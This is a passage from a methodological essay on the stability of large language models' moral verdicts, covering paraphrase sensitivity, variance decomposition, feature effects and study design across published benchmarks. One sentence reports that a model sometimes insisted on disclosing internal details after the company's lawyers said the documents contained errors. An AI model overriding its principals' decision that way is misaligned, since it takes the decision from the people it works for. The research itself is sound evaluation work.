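| Model B, paraphrases 1–3 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Model B, paraphrases 4–5 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| **Model B, average** | 42% | 46% | 50% | 54% | 58% |

Both models have a monotonicity of 1. In Model A, higher stakes never make the action less likely, and the wording only affects how high they must be before the verdict changes. A researcher could therefore say that higher stakes favour the action without being able to predict the verdict at level 3. In Model B, higher stakes make the action more likely in three paraphrases and less likely in the other two, so the small rise in the average doesn't describe any of them. The stability score is 0.19 for Model A and 0.44 for Model B, so it doesn't show that the stakes have a steadier effect in Model A.

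We can't tell from the published averages which of these patterns a real model follows. But with 100 answers in each version, the data are detailed enough to calculate the direction of the feature's effect separately for each paraphrase. If all five agreed, that would be encouraging but limited evidence, because at 95% confidence the direction could still be reversed in up to 45% of other wordings.

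Model A's decisiveness is only 0.36, although none of its answers is random. This matters for the data request, where six of the nine models scored below 0.20. Libert and colleagues interpret these scores to mean that the same prompt produces opposite verdicts roughly half the time. But decisiveness uses the share averaged over paraphrases, so it combines randomness within a prompt with differences between prompts:

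p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p(1 − p) within paraphrases + variance between them.

Llama 3.3's published scores on the data request, a stability of 0.59 and a decisiveness of 0.15, imply that differences between paraphrases account for roughly a fifth of the total variation in its verdicts. The rest corresponds to a split of about 78:22 across repeated runs of a typical paraphrase, which is a good deal of variation but less than a coin toss would produce.

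The best evidence that a consideration can have a steady effect on an unsteady model comes from the dilemmas with added facts. GPT-5.4 scored low on stability, monotonicity and decisiveness in the data request, but its Pareto viability there was 1.0. Once the added facts settled the matter, it chose the right option in nearly all of 1,000 answers, spread over every paraphrase and level. With an average that close to 100%, the facts must have worked in every paraphrase. But these facts were designed to be decisive, and a consideration that competes with others may be less dependable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.43 on the same measure, or about 71% correct choices. It sometimes insisted on disclosing the details even after the company's lawyers had said that the internal documents contained errors.

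Three scenarios with one graded feature each cannot show whether this pattern is general. They also don't test how two features interact, and some steps change more than one thing. For example, a spill that reaches a school differs from a contained breach in both size and who is at risk.

### Features that change human judgments

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* covers far more dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer started from MoralChoice's ambiguous set and kept only scenarios in which annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the rule in question. GPT-4o then wrote up to three variations of each, which the researchers reviewed by hand. One variation states the benefit of breaking the rule, another vividly describes the victims' suffering, and a third replaces strangers with someone close. In one scenario, killing a gang's leader is the only way to free hostages. Its variations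 add that the killing could prevent innocent deaths, that the hostages can be heard screaming on a recording, or that the hostages are your family.

The final set has 302 dilemmas, with 269 variations in consequence, 138 in emotion and 178 in relationship. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times at temperature 1, ten times in each of six question forms based on those of Scherrer and colleagues. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over the forms and measured how much each variation changed the probability of breaking the rule. They treat the mean change over all dilemmas as an average marginal component effect (AMCE).

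Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5–15 percentage points. On average, stating the consequences had the largest effect, followed by emotion and then relationship, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotion and relationship. The study had no control with morally irrelevant additions, so some of the effect of consequences and emotion could come from the extra text, which lengthens the average description from 36 words to 46 or 49. Length probably doesn't explain the relationship effect, because those descriptions average 38 words.

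These shifts are reliable for the collection of dilemmas but not for any single one. With 60 answers to each version and a split near 50:50, the change measured in one dilemma has a margin of error of up to 18 points either way from sampling alone. Averaged over 269 dilemmas, that margin falls to about 1 point. A researcher could therefore be confident that a model responds to stated consequences in general, but unable to say that they changed its verdict about the kidnapping.

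Sauter and Schirmer also compared each model's average probability of breaking the rule with and without the variation. The slope of the fitted line was close to 1, so models that usually followed the rule shifted about as much as models that were more evenly divided. This is consistent with a feature having a similar effect on models that reach different verdicts. It is weaker evidence about individual dilemmas, because a model's average can hide many dilemmas where its verdict is nearly unanimous and can hardly shift. Averaging over the six question forms also doesn't show whether the effect has the same direction in each, so Model B's problem could arise here too.

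A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts in the same direction but in a different order of size. People moved by 12.2 points when the case involved someone close, 10.5 when it described suffering and 8.3 when it stated the consequences. The models that agreed most with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift the way people did. With only 20 scenarios, a correlation between a model's shifts and people's must be at least about 0.45 to differ reliably from zero, and most of the published correlations for the best-matching models are lower.

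### Is there a policy behind the answers?

Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability they found, and note that their data fit both. The first is that the model has a settled policy, which its answers reflect with an error that depends on the wording. Competing training objectives, poor generalisation to new situations or limits in moral reasoning could cause the error. The second is that the model has no such policy, and that dependence on wording is part of how it chooses, because it predicts the next token from the exact text it receives.

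In terms of *U*, the error view in its simplest form is

U = b(z) + w × feature,

where *b*(*z*) is the bias of wording *z*, and *w*, the feature's weight, is the same in every wording. If there is no policy, nothing keeps the weight constant, and the equation becomes

U = b(z) + w(z) × feature.

The two views therefore define "driver" differently. On the error view, a driver is a feature with weight in the policy. An effect measured in one wording is an imperfect estimate of that weight, and better measurement should improve the estimate. Without a policy, a driver is anything that changes the probability of the verdict, including the phrasing. A feature's effect is then specific to a model, a set of prompts and their relative frequency, and there is no truer value to estimate. "Higher stakes make the model intervene more often" is still useful, but only for the kinds of prompt the researcher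 sampled.

We can calculate an average effect whichever view is right, so the average alone can't settle the question. Suppose raising the stakes by one step adds 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 to *U* in four paraphrases of one scenario. The average of 1 would probably predict the effect in a fifth paraphrase well, as the error view leads us to expect. If the same step adds 3, −1, 2 and 0, the average is still 1, but it is almost useless for predicting the effect in a fifth paraphrase. Estimating the weights from some wordings and using them to predict answers to others would therefore provide better evidence than collecting more answers to the original prompts.

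A constant weight shows that the model behaves as if it had a policy over the tested range, but this may only reflect a regular pattern in its training text. A model with a real policy could still show widely varying weights if the wording affects how well it recognises the feature. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* found that consistency in one scenario did not predict consistency in another. This counts against a single general policy, but a model could still have a separate policy for each type of case.

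Training a model to give the same verdict across paraphrases could provide another kind of evidence. On the error view, this should reduce the error, whereas Libert and colleagues argue that no such training can be enough if there is no policy. If the trained model were also consistent on new wordings and new dilemmas, that would count against the no-policy view, although the training might have created a policy instead of uncovering one. Checking whether the features kept their original relative weights would help distinguish these two possibilities.

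Research on models' internal activations might also help. Sauter and Schirmer subtracted Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the original dilemmas from those on the variations, and averaged the differences to get a direction. Adding this direction to the activations on 32 new dilemmas increased the effect of the variations, and subtracting it reduced the effect. An internal state that carries over to new cases fits the error view better. However, their average gave more weight to dilemmas in which the variation had made the model more likely to break the rule, so the direction may simply push the model towards breaking rules. Subtracting it strongly reversed the average effect of the variations, as a general push towards following the rule would.

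### Imitation and changing standpoints

A steady feature effect would not show that a model reasons about morality. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them for appropriate reasons. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. They call proof of competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", in a passage quoted by UAB, co-author Joshua May's university.

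Some of the proposed tests resemble feature attribution. *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news report in OKDIARIO, describes a proposal to vary one detail at a time, such as the age of the person affected, the consequences of a mistake or the relationship between the people involved. It also describes a recommendation to use unfamiliar cases, such as a father who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This case superficially resembles incest, but the moral considerations are different, and a model that treats the two alike may be reacting to words associated with a taboo. An effect that appears in well-known dilemmas but disappears in cases like this is more likely to be imitation than one that persists.

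It also helps to test whether a model notices the relevant features. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, separate identifying morally relevant features from weighting them and from forming an overall judgment. They argue that existing tests rely too much on scenarios that already highlight what matters. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model identifies the same features after changes that should not matter morally, which avoids having to decide which answer is correct. If a model lists the same features every time but its verdict still varies, the instability probably arises later, when it weighs them or chooses. If the list changes with the wording, we should expect the weight *w*(*z*) to vary. Naming a feature does not show that it affects the verdict, so that effect has to be tested separately.

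A model might also have several incompatible moral standpoints and answer from a different one on different runs, which would make its verdict distribution a mixture. Suppose a model must decide whether to divert a flood from a village onto a lone farmer. In 60% of runs it reasons as a utilitarian and diverts the water whenever this saves more people. In the other 40% it holds that nobody may redirect a danger onto an innocent person, so it never diverts the water. Raising the number of villagers from one to five then increases the share of diversions by 60 percentage points. That average is correct, but the model doesn't give the number of villagers an intermediate weight in any run, because the number decides the verdict when it reasons as a utilitarian and is irrelevant otherwise.

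On this third view, a driver is relative to a standpoint. A researcher could look for standpoints by naming them in the prompt, one at a time, and measuring the effects again. If the answers became much steadier within each standpoint, and a mixture of answers from the different standpoints reproduced the original distribution, part of the apparent randomness would come from switching between coherent positions. If the answers stayed just as sensitive to paraphrase, standpoints would explain little. Naming a standpoint changes the question, so the result would show what the model can do when told which position to take, and would be only indirect evidence of what it does without that instruction.

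### The same dispute about people

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over whether people have stable moral characters. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* uses this debate to interpret its finding that irrelevant passages can shift models' verdicts. In one experiment, pleasant smells such as that of cinnamon rolls made shoppers more helpful, and in another, lawnmower noise made people less helpful. Situationists conclude from such results that character traits explain less of people's behaviour than we tend to assume.

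Their critics have replied in several ways, and each reply has a counterpart for models. Some question the experiments. For models, the equivalent questions are whether the paraphrases had the same meaning and whether the changes exceeded sampling noise. Noise can't plausibly explain a 99-point spread with 100 answers per version, but a difference in meaning could explain part of it.

Others redefine traits to include sensitivity to the situation. A person might be reliably honest with friends but not with strangers, and a model might give price a constant weight in plainly worded requests but not in emotional ones. Such a disposition is informative if it predicts behaviour in new prompts of the same kind, but it explains nothing if the researcher defines another kind of prompt every time the behaviour changes.

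Another reply is that virtue is a skill few people master, so experiments in which most people fail do not show that nobody has it. Similarly, instability in most models and scenarios does not rule out a settled policy in some, as Llama 3.3's consistency about the spill illustrates. That consistency is not evidence of virtue, because a model can also be consistent if its choices don't depend on the stakes.

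The conjoint replications by Clayton and colleagues showed that people's averages can be repeatable when their individual choices are not. A steady average effect therefore does not distinguish a settled character from a variable one, in people or in language models. But people are harder to test repeatedly. An experimenter cannot send the same shopper past a bakery a hundred times, with and without the smell, and erase the shopper's memory after each visit. Human experiments mostly compare groups, so they do not show which individuals would have behaved differently. A researcher can give a language model both versions of a prompt in separate conversations as many times as needed, and so measure directly how much that model's behaviour depends on the situation and whether a feature keeps its effect across situations.

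## How can a researcher tell whether a judgment is stable enough to attribute?

*Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a Scimex news release, describes a study in which researchers relabelled the options in self-driving-car dilemmas. They suggest assessing a model's reliability before trying to understand its behaviour. Most studies that estimate feature effects have skipped this step or done only part of it.

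### What published studies checked

The largest group of such studies uses the Moral Machine dilemmas. Takemoto tested four models in 2023, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the test to 52. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) covered 75 model configurations. The table compares these studies with the moral stories of Nie and colleagues and the game experiments in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*. "Not stated" means the main text doesn't give the information.

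| Study | Answers per scenario | Question forms | Option order randomised | Refusals | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takemoto, 2023 | one | one | not stated | left out, rate reported | not reported |
| *Large-scale moral machine experiment* | one | one | not stated | not stated | not reported |
| Takemoto, 2026 | one | one | not stated | left out, rate reported | not reported |
| Nie and colleagues | token probabilities; number not stated for chat models | several prompting methods | not stated | not stated | not reported |
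| *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* | five runs per set-up | one, plus three paraphrases for two models | not stated | not stated | spread across runs, no agreement rate |

Leaving out refusals matters more for some models than for others. In 2023, Takemoto got clear answers to about 95% of scenarios from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, nearly 100% from PaLM 2 and 80% from the smaller Llama 2 model. Takemoto omitted a larger Llama 2 model because it gave almost no clear answers. If a feature has an AMCE of 0.20 among the 80% of scenarios with clear answers, its AMCE over all scenarios could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.36, depending on what the model would have chosen in the rest. With 5% missing, the range would be 0.14 to 0.24.

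Asking 1,000 of the 50,000 scenarios a second time would have increased the number of queries by only 2% and measured agreement between the first and second answers to within about 3 percentage points.

Some published effects are large enough to imply a steady verdict even without repeated runs. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, GPT-4's AMCEs for number and for species exceed 0.9. Since these dilemmas set a larger group against a smaller one, or people against pets, an AMCE of 0.9 means that GPT-4 made the more common choice about 95% of the time. Two runs would then agree in at least 90.5% of such dilemmas (0.95² + 0.05²). Small effects don't support this inference, because an AMCE of 0.10 corresponds to a 55:45 split, which a model could produce either by choosing almost at random or by giving the same answer to each dilemma on every run.

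The scaling study shows how noise can be mistaken for a difference in values. Takemoto measured how far each model's nine AMCEs lie from people's and found that the distance falls by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size. Random answers affect this distance too, because they pull every AMCE towards zero. Using the human AMCEs given in the 52-model study, a model that answered at random would have a distance of about 1.1 to 1.2, close to the 1.2 of the smallest Llama model in that study. A model with exactly human preferences would have a distance of nearly 0.6 if noise halved all its AMCEs, about the same as the best version of GPT-4. Larger models may therefore come closer to people partly because they answer more consistently.

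Takemoto also observes that larger models lie closer to the trend line and infers that their moral judgment is more reliable. Distance from the line compares models with each other and does not show whether any of them would repeat its own answers. Takemoto expects other prompts to give results in the same direction but did not test this. However, Oh and Demberg's relabelling reversed nearly all the AMCEs of one small model.

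For models that expose token probabilities, Nie and colleagues used the probability of "yes" directly, which removes sampling noise. The study's main limitation is its small sample of 62 moral stories. If the probability of "yes" varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.4, and half the stories have a given feature, the 95% interval for the feature's effect is about ±20 percentage points. The stories also came from four earlier papers instead of a randomised design, so the estimate for one feature may include the effects of others that tend to occur with it.

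In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann and colleagues tested nine language models, varying the type of game, the moral context, the opponent and whether a low payoff would end the game. They then trained a statistical model to predict each language model's morality score from these factors, and measured each factor's importance by how much the predictions worsened when they shuffled its values. On runs not used in training, the share of variance that the predictions explained (*R*²) was 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.72 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B.

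Reporting this fit is good practice because the importance figures alone are misleading. They add up to 100% for every model, however little the factors explain. The type of game has an importance of 52.5% for Llama and 31.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Multiplying these figures by *R*² shows that it accounts for roughly 14% of the total variance for Llama and 27% for DeepSeek-R1. Backmann and colleagues left Llama, the least predictable of the four models, out of their paraphrase test.

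Some other studies do check option order. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) found that most models kept their choice close to 100% of the time when the two options swapped places. This consistency is also evidence against sampling noise, since a model that chose at random would often change its answer after the swap. *Do large language models rank moral values?* presents every pair in both orders but leaves a full exploration of prompt design outside its scope.

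### Deciding what should not matter

The researcher should first decide what to estimate. For the friend with a gambling addiction, this could be how much the friend's earlier request changes the probability that a particular model freezes the account. The model would be sampled at temperature 1, and "no verdict" would count as a separate outcome. A researcher who instead wants the effect on an assumed fixed preference may need Clayton and colleagues' reliability correction, which has the problems already described.

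The researcher can also list the changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing or changing the order of the options or their labels. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that protocol changes altered many verdicts, so the list should include those too. A change that adds evidence or a criterion for the judgment should be treated as a feature instead. The researcher should write the list before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise it is easy to decide that a paraphrase that reversed the verdict must have changed the meaning.

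With many prompts, two answers to each are enough to estimate the average sampling variance. If a model chooses an action with probability *p*, two answers disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*). The average sampling variance is therefore half the disagreement rate, or 0.08 if 16% of repeated prompts get a different verdict.

### Splitting the variance

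The researcher has to ask every version of the dilemma in every question form to separate the effect of the form from that of the feature. The table shows an imaginary model's true probability of freezing the account under each of four forms.

| Question form | No request | With request | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 20 |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 10 |
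| Average | 40% | 60% | 20 |

Let *m* be the overall average, here 0.5. Each probability can then be written as

p(z, x) = m + a(z) + x[e + d(z)] / 2,

where *x* is 1 with the request and −1 without it. The term *a*(*z*) is the amount by which form *z* raises or lowers both probabilities, *e* is the average effect of the request, and *d*(*z*) is the difference between the effect in form *z* and that average. If half the answers come from each version and every form is equally common, the variance of a single answer, coded 1 or 0, is

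m(1 − m) = mean of p(1 − p) + mean of a² + e²/4 + mean of d²/4.

The four parts are due to sampling, form, feature and the interaction between form and feature. In the example,

0.250 = 0.178 + 0.061 + 0.010 + 0.001.

Sampling accounts for 71% of the variance, the form for about 25%, the request for 4% and the interaction for 0.5%. The request's share is small even though the request raises the probability of freezing the account in every form, by 20 points on average. A feature would account for all the variance only if it decided every answer.

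The researcher can only estimate the probabilities from real data, and sampling noise makes the forms look more different than they are. The true effects in the table have a standard deviation of 7 points. With 50 answers in each cell, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 8 points, so the estimates would typically have a standard deviation of 11, and more than half of their variance would be noise. To correct for this, the researcher computes p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) for each of the two shares behind an effect, where p̂ is the observed share among *n* answers, and adds the two results. The researcher then subtracts the average of these sums from the variance of the estimates. If the study covers several dilemmas, differences between them add further components to the variance, and the same method applies.

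The split also gives the best fit that any explanation could achieve. The eight true probabilities would explain only 29% of the variance in single answers, because the rest comes from sampling. They would explain about 95% of the variance in shares calculated from 50 answers per cell. An *R*² of 0.26 would therefore be close to the maximum for predicting single answers but poor for predicting those shares.

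This makes Llama's *R*² of 0.26 hard to interpret. Backmann and colleagues think it suggests inconsistent behaviour, which is right if the five runs of each set-up differed widely. But if the five runs gave similar scores, Llama behaved consistently and the statistical model failed to capture the pattern, perhaps because the factors interact or because there were too few set-ups. Researchers could use the five runs to tell which explanation is better, by comparing the variance within set-ups with the total variance.

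### How to spend 500 calls

Suppose a researcher can afford 500 answers and wants to estimate how often a model chooses an action. The average rate is 0.5, and the rate varies between question forms with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average sampling variance within a form is then 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. By the earlier formula for the error variance, *F* forms with *n* answers each give a standard error of

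SE = √[0.09 / F + 0.16 / (F × n)].

| Forms | Answers per form | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.301 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.135 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.046 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.026 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.022 |

Moving from five forms to fifty cuts the standard error by two-thirds without adding any calls. A researcher who used five forms but treated the 500 answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.022, one-sixth of the correct value.

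Using 500 forms once each gives the smallest error, but the researcher cannot then separate differences between forms from sampling noise. Sampling two answers per form makes this possible and increases the error only slightly. The practical limit is finding enough forms with the same meaning. Combining five paraphrases, two option orders and five sets of labels gives fifty forms, but they are not independent. If most of the variation comes from the paraphrases, the error will be close to that for five forms.

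### Comparing feature levels within the same form

Estimating a feature's effect requires two versions of the dilemma, so each gets 250 of the 500 answers. If both versions appear in the same form, the difference between their probabilities is

p(z, with) − p(z, without) = e + d(z).

The constant shift *a*(*z*) cancels because it is in both probabilities. The interaction *d*(*z*) remains, so the estimate still depends on which forms the researcher chose. The table gives approximate standard errors for the effect, assuming the same variation between forms as before.

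| Design | Effect is the same in every form | Effect varies between forms (standard deviation 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Five forms for one version, five others for the other | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Same five forms for both versions | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Same fifty forms for both versions | 0.036 | 0.038 |

Using the same forms for both versions makes the biggest difference. After that, adding more forms helps only to the extent that the effect varies from form to form.

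*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models say "no" more often than "yes" in moral dilemmas. If both versions ask "Would you freeze the account?", this tendency lowers the probability of "yes" in both and at least partly cancels when they are compared. If one version instead asks "Would you leave the account alone?", the tendency will look like an effect of the request.

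A robustness check can be useless if it treats position bias as constant when the bias varies between dilemmas. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), option A was always the larger, younger or higher-status group. To check for position bias, the researchers subtracted 0.05 or 0.10 from every share of A answers and found that the ranking of countries never reversed. But subtracting the same amount from every number can't change their order, so the ranking would have held however strong the bias was. Position bias is likely to be stronger in evenly balanced dilemmas than in one-sided ones, and only swapping the options would reveal that difference.

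The researcher should report the effect's sign and size in each form, as well as the average effect. Libert and colleagues' monotonicity scores do not show these per-form results. If the effect has the same sign in all of fifty randomly chosen forms, the researcher can be 95% confident that it reverses in at most 6% of other forms. With only five forms, that limit is 45%.

However, spreading 500 answers over fifty forms leaves only five per version in each form. If the request raises the probability from 40% to 60%, the observed difference in a form will have the wrong sign 17% of the time and be zero 20% of the time. It is therefore better to estimate how much the effect varies across forms and calculate how often it would reverse. If the effects are roughly normally distributed with an average of 20 points and a standard deviation of 10, the effect would reverse in about 2% of forms, compared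 with 16% if the standard deviation were 20.

### Why a stability cut-off can bias the effect

Dropping every scenario below a minimum level of stability selects scenarios by their outcome, since stability is a property of the verdicts. This can change the estimated effect even with unlimited data. No theory determines where to set the minimum either, and the MoralChoice thresholds are only conventions.

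In the earlier table for the gambling example, the sum at stake ranged from $20 to $200,000, and the friend's request always added 1 to *U*, the value of freezing the account. The average effect of the request over the five sums is 9.9 percentage points. The next table shows how this figure changes when the unstable cases are treated differently. It uses the true probabilities, so none of the changes come from sampling.

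| Treatment of unstable cases | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 9.9 |
| Keep each version in which at least 90% of answers agree | 16.4 |
| Keep a sum only if both its versions pass that test | 2.0 |
| Keep everything, but give steadier sums more weight | 3.5 |

The second row is too high because the screen removes different sums from the two groups. At $20,000, the model freezes the account 95% of the time with the request and 88% without it, so the screen keeps only the version with the request. The remaining versions with the request therefore involve larger sums on average than those without it, and the estimate includes part of the effect of money. A study that randomises features and asks about each scenario once, like those based on the Moral Machine, would have this problem if it dropped unstable scenarios.

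Screening whole pairs keeps the comparison fair but leaves only the $20 and $200,000 cases, where the verdict is so one-sided that the request can hardly change it. The resulting estimate of 2.0 points is correct for those two sums but wrong for the full set. Weighting each sum by the precision of its estimate, a standard way to combine results, has the same problem to a lesser degree because it gives nearly 60% of the weight to the $200,000 case, where the effect is smallest.

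Modelling the unstable cases avoids these problems if the statistical model is right. A logistic regression with terms for the sum, the request, the question form and their interactions would estimate that the request adds 1 to *U* at every sum, and its predictions would reproduce the average of 9.9 points. The regression assumes that the probabilities follow the logistic curve, which would be false if the language model answered some dilemmas at random. A researcher could test that assumption by predicting verdicts for dilemmas and question forms left out of the fitting.

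Researchers can safely exclude a paraphrase if readers who haven't seen the verdicts decide that it changes the meaning, because the exclusion doesn't depend on the outcome. They can also exclude dilemmas that people find confusing, but the results then apply to a narrower population of dilemmas.

A researcher can set a cut-off for precision instead of one for stability. Suppose that an effect smaller than 10 percentage points would not matter for the study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the 5% level, the standard error must be about 3.6 points or less. If the effect varies between forms with a standard deviation of 10 points, five forms are too few, however many answers the researcher collects, because the variation between forms alone produces a standard error of 4.5 points. Twenty forms would need about 21 answers per version in each form, or 840 in total. A model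 that is stable enough for one question could therefore be too unstable for another.

### Four possible outcomes

The table gives imaginary results for the friend's request in three question forms. Each row is a different model.

| Result | Freezes, no request | Freezes, with request |
|---|---|---|
| Stable verdict, stable effect | 2%, 1%, 3% | 97%, 99%, 98% |
| Unstable verdict, stable effect | 30%, 50%, 65% | 50%, 70%, 85% |
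| Verdict never varies | 99%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| Neither stable | 20%, 60%, 85% | 70%, 45%, 60% |

These labels apply to a particular feature and set of dilemmas, not to a model as a whole. The largest model in Oh and Demberg's study was fairly steady in choosing people over pets but not in choosing between men and women.

When both the verdict and the effect are stable, the researcher can attribute individual verdicts. In the first row, the researcher can reasonably say that the model froze the account because of the request, meaning that it would almost certainly not have done so otherwise. This claim covers only the tested version of the model and similar forms of the question. GPT-4's preference for larger groups may also meet both conditions, but the published AMCEs come from a single prompt.

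When the verdict is unstable but the effect is stable, the claim should be about probabilities. In the second row, the request raises the probability of freezing the account by 20 points in every form. In the first of those forms, the model freezes the account in 50 of 100 runs with the request, but it would do so in about 30 of 100 without it. The researcher therefore can't say that the request caused any one answer, so this effect can't reliably explain the advice to someone who received it once.

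If a model gives the same verdict in every case tested, the differences between those cases did not affect it. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found nearly constant verdicts in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They asked 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, how to allocate a kidney between two patients, one of whom had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs before the diagnosis. They ran ten separate sessions for each condition at temperature 1. Most configurations chose to allocate the kidney at random in nearly every session, whereas 67.6% of people gave it to the patient without the harmful habit.

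The features still affected other judgments. Models held the patient much less responsible for the kidney failure when the patient had no access to information about the risk. They also rated it unfair to base the decision on the patient's behaviour (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people). So an effect of zero on the allocation does not show that the models ignored responsibility. In the reasoning traces that Hosseini and colleagues inspected, models usually acknowledged responsibility and then set it aside for fairness, although a trace does not prove what determined the answer.

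A constant verdict may change when the researcher tests a wider range of cases. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to decide at random in every kidney and lung-cancer trial. In a version about hip surgery, where smoking raises the risk of infection and slow healing, it favoured the non-smoker 85% of the time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that models rarely flipped a coin between patients. Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" did not change Hosseini and colleagues' result, so they attribute the difference to their own patients being otherwise identical.

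A model may also give the same answer each time because that answer is always in the same position. In the prompts that Hosseini and colleagues published, "Decide Randomly" is always the last option. A preference for the last option would therefore produce the same allocations, though it would not explain the fairness ratings. Researchers could test for this preference by shuffling the options, but not by repeating the same prompt. Hosseini and colleagues rightly base their main conclusions on averages for each configuration, rather than counting ten nearly identical replies from one model as ten independent observations.

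If neither the verdict nor the effect is stable, the researcher can report how much of the variation comes from sampling and how much from the form, but should not attribute the verdict to the request. In the last row of the table, the request changes the probability by +50, −15 and −25 points. The average is about +3, which does not describe any of the three forms. The researcher might look for a narrower set of forms in which the effect is consistent, such as those that ask for the verdict before the explanation. They would need to confirm that result with new answers, because even with no real effect, the estimates from three forms will all have the same sign about a quarter of the time.
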